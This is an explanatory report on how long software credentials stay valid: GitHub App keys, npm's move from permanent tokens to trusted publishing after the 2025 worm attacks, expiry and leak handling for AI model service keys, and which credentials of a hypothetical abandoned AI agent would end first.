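An expiry date on an App key could cause a large outage. If the maintainer of an App with 300 installations missed the date, the App would stop working for all 300 organisations at once, and none of them could fix it. An expiry date is also less useful when the owner keeps the key in a vault, because a thief can't copy the key.

An App can have up to 25 valid private keys, so its owner can rotate keys without interruption, which reduces the risk of an outage. GitHub recommends this and could email reminders, as it does for personal access tokens.

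GitHub limits how many private keys an App can have but not how long they last. Until November 2024 an App could have any number of keys, and GitHub (2024) explained that this encouraged developers to share them among several parties. It then set a limit of 25. More than 99.99% of Apps were already below the limit. The rest kept their existing keys but couldn't create another until they had fewer than 25. GitGuardian found 474 live keys for 440 Apps, so some Apps had more than one working key in public.

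GitHub also makes it harder to retire an App properly, because an owner can't delete an App's only private key without first generating a new one. This rule prevents owners from accidentally locking the App out, but it means that an owner who has finished with an App has to delete the whole App, or create another permanent key and throw it away. BuildBuddy, which makes tools for building software, took its App down after GitGuardian told it about a key that had leaked in June 2025.

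GitHub could start by applying its one-year disuse rule to App keys. This would probably have revoked Crusher.dev's key in about 2024, unless something had kept using it. The rule wouldn't have helped the CDC if its App was still in use. For keys still in use, GitHub could warn the owner as soon as it found the key in public code and revoke it a few days later, giving the owner time to replace it.

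## npm: replacing permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones

GitHub also owns npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. After attackers used stolen tokens to spread malicious code through npm in 2025, GitHub revoked every permanent publishing token, whether or not it had leaked, and limited new ones to 90 days. It hasn't done this for App keys. GitHub also urged maintainers, the people who look after packages, to stop storing publishing tokens and use identity federation, which supplies a new token for each release.

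### What a publishing token allows

A package is code that programmers can add to their own programs. The online shop's website might use one package to format prices and another to display a calendar, and both may rely on other packages. GitHub calls npm the largest package repository in the world and says it receives more than 30,000 packages a day.

A publishing token lets a program release a new version of a package in the maintainer's name. A thief with the token can add malicious code without knowing the maintainer's password, and the code reaches everyone who installs that version. Build software often installs new versions automatically, so a company could be running the code before anyone has looked at it. Most of the harm from a stolen npm token is therefore to people other than its owner, whereas a leaked AWS key mainly endangers the owner's account. This probably made GitHub more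 willing than AWS to act without the owner's consent.

npm's "classic" tokens had no expiry date. According to npm's documentation from 2025, they had the same permissions as the user who created them, and npm's software created one whenever a user logged in. A maintainer could therefore have permanent tokens on several computers without having asked for any. In December 2022, GitHub's *Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens* (2022) introduced a second type. Owners could limit a granular token to certain packages and give it an expiry date, but they could also keep using classic tokens, and did so for almost three more years.

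### The thefts of 2025

On 14 September 2025 GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself). It searched infected maintainers' computers for credentials. Unit 42 explains that the worm used any npm token it found to log in as the maintainer, added itself to the maintainer's other packages and published them. When other maintainers installed those packages, the worm collected their tokens too. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages.

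A second version of the worm began spreading on 24 November. Two days later it had infected 754 packages, according to GitGuardian. It uploaded the stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories, which allowed GitGuardian to study them.

GitGuardian found 33,185 different credentials from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 (about 11%) still worked when it tested them. Like the 10% for App keys, this isn't a survival rate. GitGuardian thinks owners had already revoked many of the credentials. On average, each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an owner who deleted it from one file would usually have left other copies behind.

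GitGuardian classed 59% of the machines as build machines rather than personal computers. Build machines automatically test software and prepare it for release. They publish without a person present, so many projects stored a long-lived token for them.

The data are less informative about npm tokens. GitHub tokens made up 1,071 of the 3,760 working credentials, partly because the worm needed one to upload what it had stolen. Soon after the attack, the security company Wiz reported that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*. *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*, by the security company Entro, found important cloud credentials that still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

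GitHub had planned to revoke all classic tokens on 19 November, five days before the second attack, but did so on 9 December, 15 days after it. If GitHub had kept to the plan, any classic tokens the worm stole would have been useless. The worm might still have spread with granular tokens, and nobody has published how many tokens of each type it used. GitHub didn't explain the postponement in its December announcement, although it mentioned compatibility problems in November that affected older versions of Yarn, another program for installing packages.

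### How GitHub changed the rules

After the first attack, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed limiting granular tokens to seven days. Socket, a security company, reports that GitHub asked maintainers for comments and adjusted its rollout within days. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) then cut the default lifetime of tokens that can publish from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90 days, where previously there had been none.

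The table gives the main changes. The exact day in October comes from *After major attack*, an article on the German news site heise online, and the other dates come from GitHub.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Trusted publishing, npm's form of identity federation, becomes generally available |
| 13 October 2025 | New granular tokens that can publish last at most 90 days |
| 5 November 2025 | Maintainers can no longer create classic tokens |
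| 9 December 2025 | GitHub revokes all classic tokens, and logging in by hand gives access for two hours |
| 3 February 2026 | The last older granular tokens that can publish expire |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can require a person to approve each release |
| 31 July 2026 | GitHub announces that tokens that skip the second login check can no longer manage accounts |
| 3 September 2026 | A package can have several trusted publishing rules |
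| 2 October 2026 | GitHub announces that unused trusted publishing rules expire after two days |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second login check can no longer publish directly |

GitHub also applied the limits to existing tokens. In September 2025 it had told owners that their granular tokens would keep their expiry dates. In November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) reversed this and moved any expiry date after 3 February 2026 to that day. After that day, every token that could publish had at most 90 days left, even if its owner had abandoned the package.

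Revoking all the classic tokens was also less disruptive than revoking an unknown AWS key would be. Anyone can install public packages without a token, so if the maintainer's token stops working, the shop can still install the calendar package and only new releases are delayed. However, companies that used classic tokens to install private packages faced broken builds.

A thief who copies a 90-day token on a random day can use it for 45 days on average, compared with three and a half days for a seven-day token. Either period would have been long enough for the November worm, whose activity peaked within a morning. Shorter lifetimes mainly help against thieves who collect tokens and use them later.

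The main objection in The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) is that maintainers can still create 90-day tokens that skip two-factor authentication. Build machines use these tokens because nobody is there to supply the second factor. The article calls them "extremely similar" to classic tokens.

A thief could also get around the 90-day limit by using such a token to create others or to add himself as a maintainer. GitHub announced in July 2026 that it would end this (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*) and confirmed the change at the end of that month (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*). The tokens can still publish until January 2027.

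### Trusted publishing step by step

The Python store PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), by a security company, describes the exchange there. npm's version works in much the same way. Suppose the shop's developer publishes her own price-formatting package and keeps its code on GitHub:

1. She registers a rule with npm that names her GitHub account, the repository and the file that describes the release job.
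2. When she releases a new version, GitHub starts the job on one of its machines.
3. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and job are running. The statement also names npm as its recipient.
4. The job sends the statement to npm, which checks the signature and compares the details with her rule.
5. If they match, npm issues a publishing token that works only for that package and expires within minutes.
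6. The job publishes the new version and discards the token.

The developer never handles the token, and no copy remains on the build machine. Optimism, a blockchain project that moved its packages to this system, lists the token's lifetime as minutes. If the developer releases a version once a month and each token lasts ten minutes, a usable token exists for two hours a year, whereas a classic token would have been usable all year.

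These are the lifetimes under npm's current rules, with classic tokens for comparison:

| Credential or rule | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| Classic token, until 9 December 2025 | No expiry date |
| Granular token that can publish | 7 days by default, 90 days at most |
| Granular token that can only read | Chosen by the owner, with long lifetimes still possible |
| Session after logging in by hand | 2 hours |
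| Token from trusted publishing | Minutes |
| Trusted publishing rule before its first release | 2 days |
| Trusted publishing rule after its first release | No expiry date |

Malicious code that gets into the release job can request a publishing token just as the legitimate software does, so GitHub (2025) overstated the protection when it wrote that nobody can extract or reuse trusted publishing credentials. In npm's example, a single job installs the packages the project depends on and then publishes the new version, so a malicious package could run inside it. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm's software runs installation scripts only if the user allows them, which makes this less likely.

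### Broken builds and maintainers left out

When GitHub revoked the classic tokens, release jobs that depended on them began to fail. The build service CircleCI told customers who saw authorisation errors to create granular tokens and keep track of the expiry dates themselves. To keep releases from failing, a maintainer has to replace a token with the maximum lifetime about four times a year, and one with the default lifetime every week.

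GitHub acknowledged that frequently replacing tokens is difficult for automated releases and recommended trusted publishing instead, but many maintainers couldn't use it. At first it worked only with GitHub's and GitLab's own build machines, a restriction that Datadog Security Labs warned could be a real obstacle for some projects. GitHub added CircleCI in April 2026. Companies that run their own build machines still can't use it, although npm plans to support them. GitHub said in September 2025 that it was working on support for Microsoft's Azure Pipelines, but npm's documentation still doesn't list it.

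Even maintainers on supported services sometimes had to keep a token. Until September 2026 a package could have only one trusted publishing rule. A project with separate jobs for test and finished versions therefore needed a workaround or a long-lived token, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). According to npm's documentation, a package must also exist before its maintainer can create a rule, so she needs another way to publish the first version. Trusted publishing doesn't cover installing private packages either, so a build that needs them still has to store a token, though it can be read-only. Such a token may still have a long lifetime, according to ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet*, a software company's guide for its users. A thief couldn't publish with it but could copy a company's private code.

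Setting up the rule can also be frustrating. According to philna.sh (2026), npm's instructions left out or obscured some of the necessary steps, and other maintainers had similar trouble. npm doesn't check a rule when the maintainer saves it, so a misspelt file name causes an error only at the next release. Since October 2026 the maintainer has also had to make that release within two days or create the rule again, which is a nuisance for a package that changes once a year.

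These difficulties mostly arise once. npm estimates that a maintainer with many packages can use a script to set up about 80 of them in five minutes. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, writes that trusted publishing needs little or no maintenance once it is set up.

### How many have moved

GitHub had intended to let projects adopt trusted publishing at their own pace, but after the September 2025 attack it urged them to switch as soon as possible. Its announcements don't give the number of packages that have switched. In 2026 the security company Bloom Security found a flaw that affected more than 1,500 packages with trusted publishing rules, so at least that many had set it up. This figure doesn't show what share of all packages had done so, because Bloom counted only those with the flaw.

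RubyGems, the package registry for Ruby, followed PyPI in adopting the same system in December 2023. Rust's crates.io did so in July 2025 and Microsoft's NuGet in September 2025. PyPI lets maintainers choose between this system and ordinary API tokens. GitHub has gone further at npm by limiting the tokens of maintainers who don't switch.

The cloud providers AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud use the same kind of federation and accept GitHub's signed statements, as some AI model services now do. The cloud account's owner has to create a rule for this, as a maintainer does at npm.

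### What the change did not stop

Thefts continued after npm removed classic tokens. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that on 19 May 2026 attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in one hour. Any token with an hour of validity left would have been enough for this. The report doesn't break the attack down by type of credential, so it's unclear whether 90-day tokens were responsible.

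Two-hour sessions don't prevent phishing either. The Hacker News points to an earlier attack on popular packages in which the attacker used a fake email to get a maintainer's password and one-time code. An attacker who did the same today would get only a two-hour session, but publishing takes minutes.

GHAPPIER, a malicious program that the security company CloudSEK reported in September 2026, spread through trusted publishing itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how an attacker who could already change a project's code on GitHub altered its release job and had GitHub's machines publish a malicious version, which was the latest version for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK suspects that the attacker got in through a developer's infected computer and found no evidence that the program compromised any organisation.

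The malicious version also had a valid provenance record, which states where a package came from and which build produced it. The release did come from the right repository, but the attacker controlled what was in it. CloudSEK wrote that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". With trusted publishing, anyone who can change the repository and its release job may be able to publish, so an attacker can use a stolen GitHub login instead of a stolen npm token. The GitHub login may also stay valid much longer than npm's short-lived tokens, which last a few minutes.

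Bloom found that npm identified a repository by its name, and that a rule stayed in force after the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository. Someone else could then take over the abandoned name, and npm would accept releases from the new owner. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that the affected packages had more than a million downloads a month. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

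The low maintenance Larson described also makes a rule easy to forget, and unlike a 90-day token, a rule had no expiry date. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A rule's first successful release now ties it to the repository's permanent identity, and a rule expires if it produces no release within two days. GitHub hasn't said whether it also tied older rules to their repositories. Maintainers can protect themselves by deleting any rule whose repository has moved, and by removing a repository's rule before they delete the repository.

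The cloud providers' rules had a similar weakness because they normally compare a part of GitHub's statement that contained only names. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent identification numbers there, and statements for repositories created after 18 June include them automatically.

Staged publishing, which GitHub has offered since May 2026, adds a protection that doesn't depend on how long a token lasts. A build can upload a new version, but a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone else can install it. This would probably have stopped the GHAPPIER release unless the attacker also controlled the maintainer's npm login. Trusted publishing rules created since 3 September 2026 allow only staged releases by default, while those created before 20 May still publish directly unless the maintainer replaces them.

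npm warns that a token restricted to staging can still mark versions as outdated and change which existing version people get by default. Staging also requires someone to approve every release, which partly defeats the purpose of automating releases. For an abandoned package, though, this requirement protects users, because a malicious version won't reach them if no maintainer is around to approve it.

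## Keys for AI model services

None of the five AI model companies compared here clearly gives every key an expiry date, although they entered the business long after AWS and npm and could have done so from the start. OpenAI and xAI disable keys that they learn have leaked, while AWS still leaves that to the owner.

### How long the keys last

The table covers OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which its documentation now calls SpaceXSI), Hugging Face, and OpenRouter, a reseller that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. "Not stated" means that the documents used for that entry don't settle the point, so the company may still have a rule.

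| Issuer | Does a key expire by default? | Can the owner set a date? | Does disuse end it? | What happens if it appears in public? | Identity federation | Date of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated, except for admin keys, which have an expiry field | Not stated | OpenAI disables it and tells the owner | Not stated | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | The owner chooses a period or "Never" | Yes, but only when creating the key | Not stated | GitHub tells Anthropic; the next step is not stated | Yes | November 2026 |
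| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | xAI disables it and emails the owner | Not stated | October 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GitHub detects it; the next step is not stated | Not stated | January and October 2025 |
| OpenRouter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GitHub detects it and can test it; the next step is not stated | Not stated | January and July 2025 |

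The Hugging Face and OpenRouter entries come from GitHub's announcements, including *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025), which cover detection but not how long keys last. The OpenAI expiry field comes from OpenAI's *Admin API Keys*, which describes keys for managing an organisation's account, not the ordinary keys that programs use to send requests to a model.

Anthropic gives the most detail on key lifetimes. According to its *Authentication*, an owner creating a key on the company's website can choose three hours, one day, seven days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never". Anthropic recommends "Never" only for keys that the owner keeps in a secrets manager and rotates herself. "Never" is unavailable if her organisation has set a maximum lifetime.

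The owner can't change the expiry date afterwards, so she has to replace an old key if she wants it to expire. Similarly, according to the *API key expiration policy* of Mistral, a French AI company, administrators can set a maximum lifetime for new keys, but this limit is off by default and doesn't affect existing keys, even those without an expiry date. GitHub went further at npm by shortening the lifetimes of tokens that maintainers already had.

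Anthropic emails a key's creator seven days before the key expires if it lasts at least 14 days, and one day before if it lasts between seven and 14 days. Shorter-lived keys expire without warning. A developer who wants to avoid a surprise outage therefore has some reason to choose a longer lifetime or "Never".

Anthropic also ties its newer keys to a person or a service account. A personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, and a service account key stops working when an administrator retires the account. Older workspace keys keep working after their creators leave. Anthropic recommends replacing them but still accepts them. Tying keys to accounts deals well with departing employees but does little about forgotten programs, because administrators don't retire service accounts they have forgotten.

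Programs that run on the large cloud platforms or on GitHub's build machines can use identity federation to access Anthropic's services without a stored Anthropic key. Anthropic warns that this offers less protection if the program proves its identity with a permanent cloud key.

### How many keys leak

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in public GitHub uploads in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They made up about 4.5% of all the credentials it found that year, a total that grew by 34%. About 113,000 of the AI credentials were keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

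Part of the increase comes from growth in public code. Public uploads grew by about 43%, so leaked AI credentials per upload rose by about 27%. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services, and it now classifies some keys as AI keys that it would once have counted as generic.

The company counted strings that its detectors recognised, whether or not they worked. It also tested 24,008 credentials from public settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Many of these credentials were for databases and search services, so 8.8% is a poor estimate of the share of valid keys among the 1.28 million.

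The MCP files also show one way that AI keys get into public code. Suppose the shop's developer connects a model to a search service and to the shop's database. She needs a credential for each, and GitGuardian found that popular setup guides tell users to put them directly in the settings file. If she uploads that file with the rest of her project, she publishes both credentials.

Leaks of keys for such supporting services grew about five times as fast as leaks of the main AI companies' own keys. Leaks of OpenRouter keys grew faster than those of any other type GitGuardian tracks, while leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed about level.

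### Why new providers lag

When GitHub began forwarding leaked OpenAI keys, it wrote that finding a key, passing it on and having OpenAI disable it took "just a few seconds". If a provider has no such arrangement, the warning goes only to the people responsible for the code, if anyone detects the key.

A company that joins GitHub's partner programme describes what its keys look like and must provide an internet address that can receive matches. GitHub then searches public repositories and public npm packages and sends the company any key it finds. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the company checks the key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists Anthropic as a partner, but Anthropic's page on authentication doesn't describe what the company does with the reports.

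GitHub can also detect a company's keys without a partnership. For example, it recognises credentials from the password manager 1Password and the database service Airtable, and warns the repository's owners without telling either company. If the owners ignore the warning, the key stays valid and public.

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025. GitHub added its keys to secret scanning in about August or September, according to GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025), so for much of the year it did not scan for the DeepSeek keys that developers were uploading. In March 2026, GitHub added a check for whether a DeepSeek key is valid, according to DevOps.com's *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*.

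The delay isn't only because the services are new. GitHub added support for Cohere and Mistral keys in the same batch as DeepSeek's, although both companies had been selling access to models for well over a year. GitGuardian has found keys from more than 1,270 providers, some of which change their systems without notice. Someone has to write and maintain a pattern and a test for each service, so small providers with few leaked keys are a low priority.

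Validity checks also fall behind when established providers change their keys. GitHub recognises, reports and blocks uploads of all Anthropic's key types. It can check whether keys of the older type are still valid, but as of November 2026 it could not yet do this for the user and service account keys that Anthropic now recommends.

Companies can look for leaks outside GitHub. OpenAI disables keys it detects anywhere on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. The partner programme wouldn't find a key that leaked only through a web page.

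### The leaked xAI key

On 2 March 2025 GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI key in a settings file that an xAI employee had uploaded to a public GitHub repository. The system emailed the employee automatically. The employee's address ended in x.ai, but the email was one of hundreds like it and nobody at GitGuardian looked further.

Almost two months later Philippe Caturegli, the consultant who also examined the CISA leak, wrote on LinkedIn that he had found the key. He tagged GitGuardian, which tested the key and found that it still worked. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Some had names suggesting that xAI had trained them on SpaceX data.

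GitGuardian gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2025 | GitGuardian detects the key and emails the employee |
| 30 April, 11 a.m. US Eastern time | GitGuardian emails xAI's safety address, after a few hours spent looking for a security contact |
| 30 April, about 11 p.m. | xAI asks GitGuardian to resubmit the report through its programme of rewards for finding security flaws |
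| A few hours later, so probably 1 May | The repository disappears and the key stops working |

Someone revoked the key after it had been public for about 60 days. GitGuardian doesn't know who, and neither xAI nor the employee answered questions from Krebs on Security. The security team may have acted on the email even while asking for a form, or the employee may have heard about Caturegli's post and deleted everything.

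The key stayed valid for 59 days after GitGuardian emailed the employee, but stopped working within a day of GitGuardian's message to the company. CISA's contractor also didn't answer GitGuardian's automatic emails. A developer may rarely check the inbox that receives such an email, and may lack the authority or inclination to act on it.

xAI leaked a second key, in effect, through somebody else. On 13 July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, uploaded a script containing an xAI key that could reach at least 52 models. Caturegli emailed him and the repository soon disappeared. However, the key still worked when Krebs on Security published its article the next day. That article attributes the first leak to DOGE as well, but the May article and the employee's email address both point to xAI.

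It is unclear when the second key stopped working. It remained valid overnight, which suggests that xAI wasn't yet disabling leaked keys automatically, or that GitHub hadn't recognised this one.

Eight days after the article, GitHub announced in *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025) that it could test xAI and OpenRouter keys. The timing may be a coincidence, since GitHub didn't connect the change with the leaks and its list covered more than 30 providers. A validity test only warns the repository's owners that a key is dangerous.

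xAI has since made a more useful change. By October 2026 xAI was a partner in GitHub's programme, and it says that it disables any leaked key and emails the owner. It hasn't published a start date or said that the 2025 leaks were the reason. Under this arrangement, the key from March 2025 would probably have stopped working on the day it leaked, even if the employee had never opened an email.

The owner can restore a key that she disabled herself, but xAI doesn't say whether she can also restore one that xAI disabled after a leak. If she can, a false alarm would cause a short outage that she could end with a few clicks. AWS worries about the same kind of interruption, but an AI company has more reason to accept it because a thief can run up charges with every request and uses computing capacity that the company could sell to someone else.

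A reseller may send thousands of customers' requests to xAI with a single key, so disabling that key would cut them all off. xAI asks resellers to attach a code identifying the customer to each request, so that it can trace a breach of its rules to one customer. This wouldn't help if the reseller's key leaked, since the thief could make up the codes.

### When the money runs out before the key does

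A forgotten AWS key often belongs to an account with a small monthly bill for stored files. An AI key usually costs nothing while nobody uses it, because customers mostly pay for the text they send to a model and receive from it. The owner of a forgotten AI account may therefore never get a bill that reminds her the key exists.

Prepaid credit can limit how much somebody uses an exposed key. Some accounts are prepaid, so the customer buys credit and the provider deducts the cost of each request. xAI's *Management API*, for example, lets a team's software monitor its prepaid credit and the deductions from it. When the credit runs out, the provider can refuse further requests even though the key is still valid.

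How much protection this gives depends on how the account is set up:

| Payment arrangement | When requests stop | What makes the key useful again |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit, topped up by hand | The credit runs out | The owner buys more credit |
| Prepaid credit, topped up automatically | The card fails or the top-ups reach a limit | A working card or a higher limit |
| Monthly bill with an enforced limit | Spending reaches the limit | A new month or a higher limit |
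| Monthly bill with a warning only | The provider suspends the account, or somebody revokes the key | Nothing needs to happen until then |

Suppose the shop's developer buys $40 of credit and spends $2 a month on product descriptions, so the credit would last 20 months. A thief who copied the key could spend it all in an afternoon, and the developer's program would then stop working. She would lose at most $40, and the failure would alert her to the problem. She might never notice a thief who quietly copied files from AWS.

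If the owner of a stolen key assumes her account has just run out of credit and buys another $40, the thief can spend that too. Only revoking the key or setting an expiry date would prevent this. A monthly limit has the same weakness, because the thief's access returns automatically at the start of each month.

Revoking an AI key normally stops charges for new requests. A thief with an AWS key, however, may have started machines that keep running at the owner's expense after she deletes the key.

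An account with no credit left also affects surveys of leaked keys. If the provider still answers a scanner's harmless test, the scanner will correctly count the key as valid, although a thief couldn't use it to run a model. A scanner could also misread a refusal for lack of credit and wrongly count the key as dead.

Spending limits don't prevent misuse that costs little. The main danger of the xAI key was access to unreleased models, and a thief could have learned a lot about them from a few cheap requests. Someone with a Gemini key may also be able to read the owner's uploaded files.

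## An abandoned AI agent: which of its credentials would end first

An AI agent usually holds credentials from several companies, each with its own rules for ending them. Nobody seems to have tracked an agent from the day its operator stopped paying attention until its last credential failed, but the companies publish enough of these rules to work out a likely order for an invented example.

### A constructed case

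Suppose the online shop's developer sets up an agent that compares suppliers' prices. It runs on a server that she rents for $6 a month. She gives it three credentials, none with an expiry date:

- a key to a model service, where the agent spends $4 a day from a prepaid balance of $200
- a classic GitHub token, which the agent uses to save its results in a private repository
- an AWS access key for storing copies of the suppliers' catalogues, which costs a few cents a month

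The server host, AWS and the model company all have the same payment card on file, and it expires in 24 months. The developer then moves on to other work and stops opening these companies' emails. Nobody else at the shop knows about the agent.

Which credential ends first depends heavily on whether the model company charges the card automatically when the balance runs low. The times below count from the day she stops checking on the agent.

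| | Next event that would end it | Who must act | Without automatic top-up | With automatic top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's work | The credit runs out | Nobody | Day 50 | About 24 months |
| GitHub token | A year passes without use | GitHub, automatically | About 14 months | About 36 months |
| Payment card | It expires | Nobody | 24 months | 24 months |
| Rented server | The host suspends the unpaid account | The host | Days or weeks after the card fails | Days or weeks after the card fails |
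| AWS access key | AWS suspends and then closes the unpaid account | AWS | About 25 months | About 25 months |
| Key to the model service | The developer revokes it, or the company closes the account or withdraws that type of key | The developer or the company | No date | No date |

The GitHub token would end first, or the AWS key if automatic top-up were on. The model key may outlast both because the large model companies don't seem to publish a rule that ends unused keys, although it is the first to become useless when the money runs out. If she had bought from Anthropic and chosen a 30-day key, the model key would have ended first.

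The card is the least certain part of the example. A bank may cancel it early after fraud, but card networks can pass a renewed card's details to companies that already charge the old one, so payments may continue after the printed date.

### Whether the agent is still running

An agent keeps running only while its server is on, the model service accepts its requests and its software works. Its credentials don't depend on any of these conditions. Each one stays valid until it expires or the company that issued it revokes it.

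In the example without top-up, the model service starts refusing requests on day 50. The agent's software may still start on schedule, but it can't choose its next action without a model. The server stays on until the card fails. By then the developer has paid the host $144, almost all of it for an idle server. When the host deletes the server, the agent's copies of the keys are deleted too. GitHub and the other companies would still accept any key they hadn't ended, but a thief would need another copy, for example from a backup.

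A running agent may also do no useful work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents around the clock on rented virtual machines in February 2026. They used OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to tools, stored notes and messaging services. By default, OpenClaw calls the model every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to go through a checklist, even if there is nothing to do. If the shop's agent did nothing else, each call would cost about eight cents.

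The agents could act on their own but rarely did, and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions. In the first days of the experiment, scheduled tasks often failed until an upgrade fixed the fault, and a person usually had to notice and restart them. The researchers told one agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, but it kept answering messages it had already answered, and they needed several days of corrections to stop it. If its operator had left, the agent might have kept replying until the credit ran out.

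This suggests that many abandoned agents would soon get stuck while still spending money. But the study lasted only two weeks and used an early version of the software, so it can't show what an agent would do after six months alone. Agents built on later models may need less prompting.

### How long the money lasts

An agent that spends $4 a day uses up a prepaid balance of $200 in 50 days. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, requests then return a billing error until the customer buys more credit. OpenAI warns that the cut-off may come late and leave a negative balance, which it deducts from the next purchase. At $4 a day, an hour's delay would cost about 17 cents.

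With automatic top-up, the agent can keep running until the card fails or somebody reads the bill. Over 24 months it would spend about $2,920. A charge of roughly $120 a month is much easier to notice than a few cents for AWS storage, so the shop's bookkeeper might well cancel it before the card fails, though she might not if she takes it for an ordinary subscription.

An inattentive customer is likely to keep a company's default settings. OpenAI turns on automatic top-up during setup unless the customer turns it off, while Anthropic's customers have to set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. A developer who kept both defaults would leave an agent with 50 days of credit at Anthropic and up to two years of payments at OpenAI.

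OpenAI also offers an optional monthly limit on automatic top-ups. If the developer set it at $60, the agent would first use up its $200 and then work for about 15 days each month. The limit would block further top-ups until the next month. Someone who checked on the 20th might conclude that the agent had stopped for good.

Credit can also expire before the agent has spent it. OpenAI and Anthropic both cancel purchased credit after one year. An agent that spent 40 cents a day would need 500 days to use up $200, so it would lose the last $54 on day 365. It could use the full amount at the server host DigitalOcean, where a separate prepaid balance for AI models and agents doesn't expire, according to the company's *How to Pay Your Bill*.

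Prepaid credit may expire without warning. In the forum thread *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*, an OpenAI customer wrote that support had told him customers must track expiry dates themselves, but that he could find none on the billing page. This is one customer's account, but it fits the general pattern that a prepaid agent can stop without anyone being told.

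Cancelling the billing plan doesn't immediately stop a prepaid agent either. OpenAI turns off automatic top-up when a customer cancels, but the customer can still use the remaining credit. If the developer had cancelled on her last day and left the full $200, the agent would still have run for 50 days. Customers who pay after use keep access until the end of the calendar month.

Neither company refunds unused credit, and Anthropic cancels it when a customer closes her account. Someone with $150 left therefore has a small reason to leave the account open, and its keys valid, in case she returns to the project.

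Large customers may have no balance that can run out. Anthropic sends organisations with a sales contract an invoice at the end of each month, so such a company's agent can keep working as long as the accounts department pays. The department may not know which program produced the charges.

### What happens when nobody pays

After a payment fails, what happens to the account depends on the company's rules for unpaid accounts. AWS closes a suspended account if the customer doesn't restore it within 30 days. AWS says in one place that the closure becomes permanent 60 days later, but elsewhere it gives 90 days. The 60-day figure may leave out the 30 days of suspension, but AWS doesn't explain the difference.

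Some server hosts follow fixed timetables, while others decide case by case. Liquid Web and EuroVPS publish exact dates. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* and Hetzner's *Payment Overview* (2025) describe the steps but not their timing.

| Company | After a missed payment | When the service stops | When the account or its data ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspends the account, with no date given | At suspension | Closure 30 days after suspension, permanent 60 or 90 days later |
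| DigitalOcean | Emails the owner and blocks new servers, while existing ones keep running | At suspension, with no fixed date | May delete the servers later, with no fixed date |
| Hetzner | Allows ten days, then sends reminders | Case by case, and sooner for new customers | Case by case |
| Liquid Web | May suspend the account | At suspension | After 28 days without payment |
| EuroVPS | Allows three days' grace | After the grace period | Service ends 15 days after the due date, and the data is kept until day 29 |
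| OpenAI, prepaid | Emails the customer about the failed top-up | When the credit runs out, with a possible delay | No date given |
| Anthropic, prepaid | Not stated | When the credit runs out | No date given |

At DigitalOcean, the shop's agent could therefore keep running for a while after the card failed. The company also tries any other card on file before it treats the account as unpaid, so one expired card may not lead to suspension. An earlier version of DigitalOcean's page set a limit of 14 days at the suspension stage, but the current version gives no time limits. EuroVPS would switch the server off within days.

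Hetzner may pass unpaid invoices to a debt collection agency, which probably has a better chance of reaching the developer than another email to an inbox she no longer reads.

An AWS suspension also affects credentials, because it applies to the whole account. A customer can't delete anything in a suspended account, so an owner who returns to clean up has to pay first. The University of Iowa, which manages AWS accounts for its staff, writes that closing an account ends access immediately. But if the owner reopens it within 90 days, its services resume, according to the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account*, and the access keys may start working again too.

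A comment under AWS's instructions describes an account that ended this way. Someone preparing for an AWS exam stopped studying and forgot to shut down the services he had been practising with. He didn't pay the bill, and AWS suspended the account. When he came back a few years later, he couldn't log in or open a new account with the same email address.

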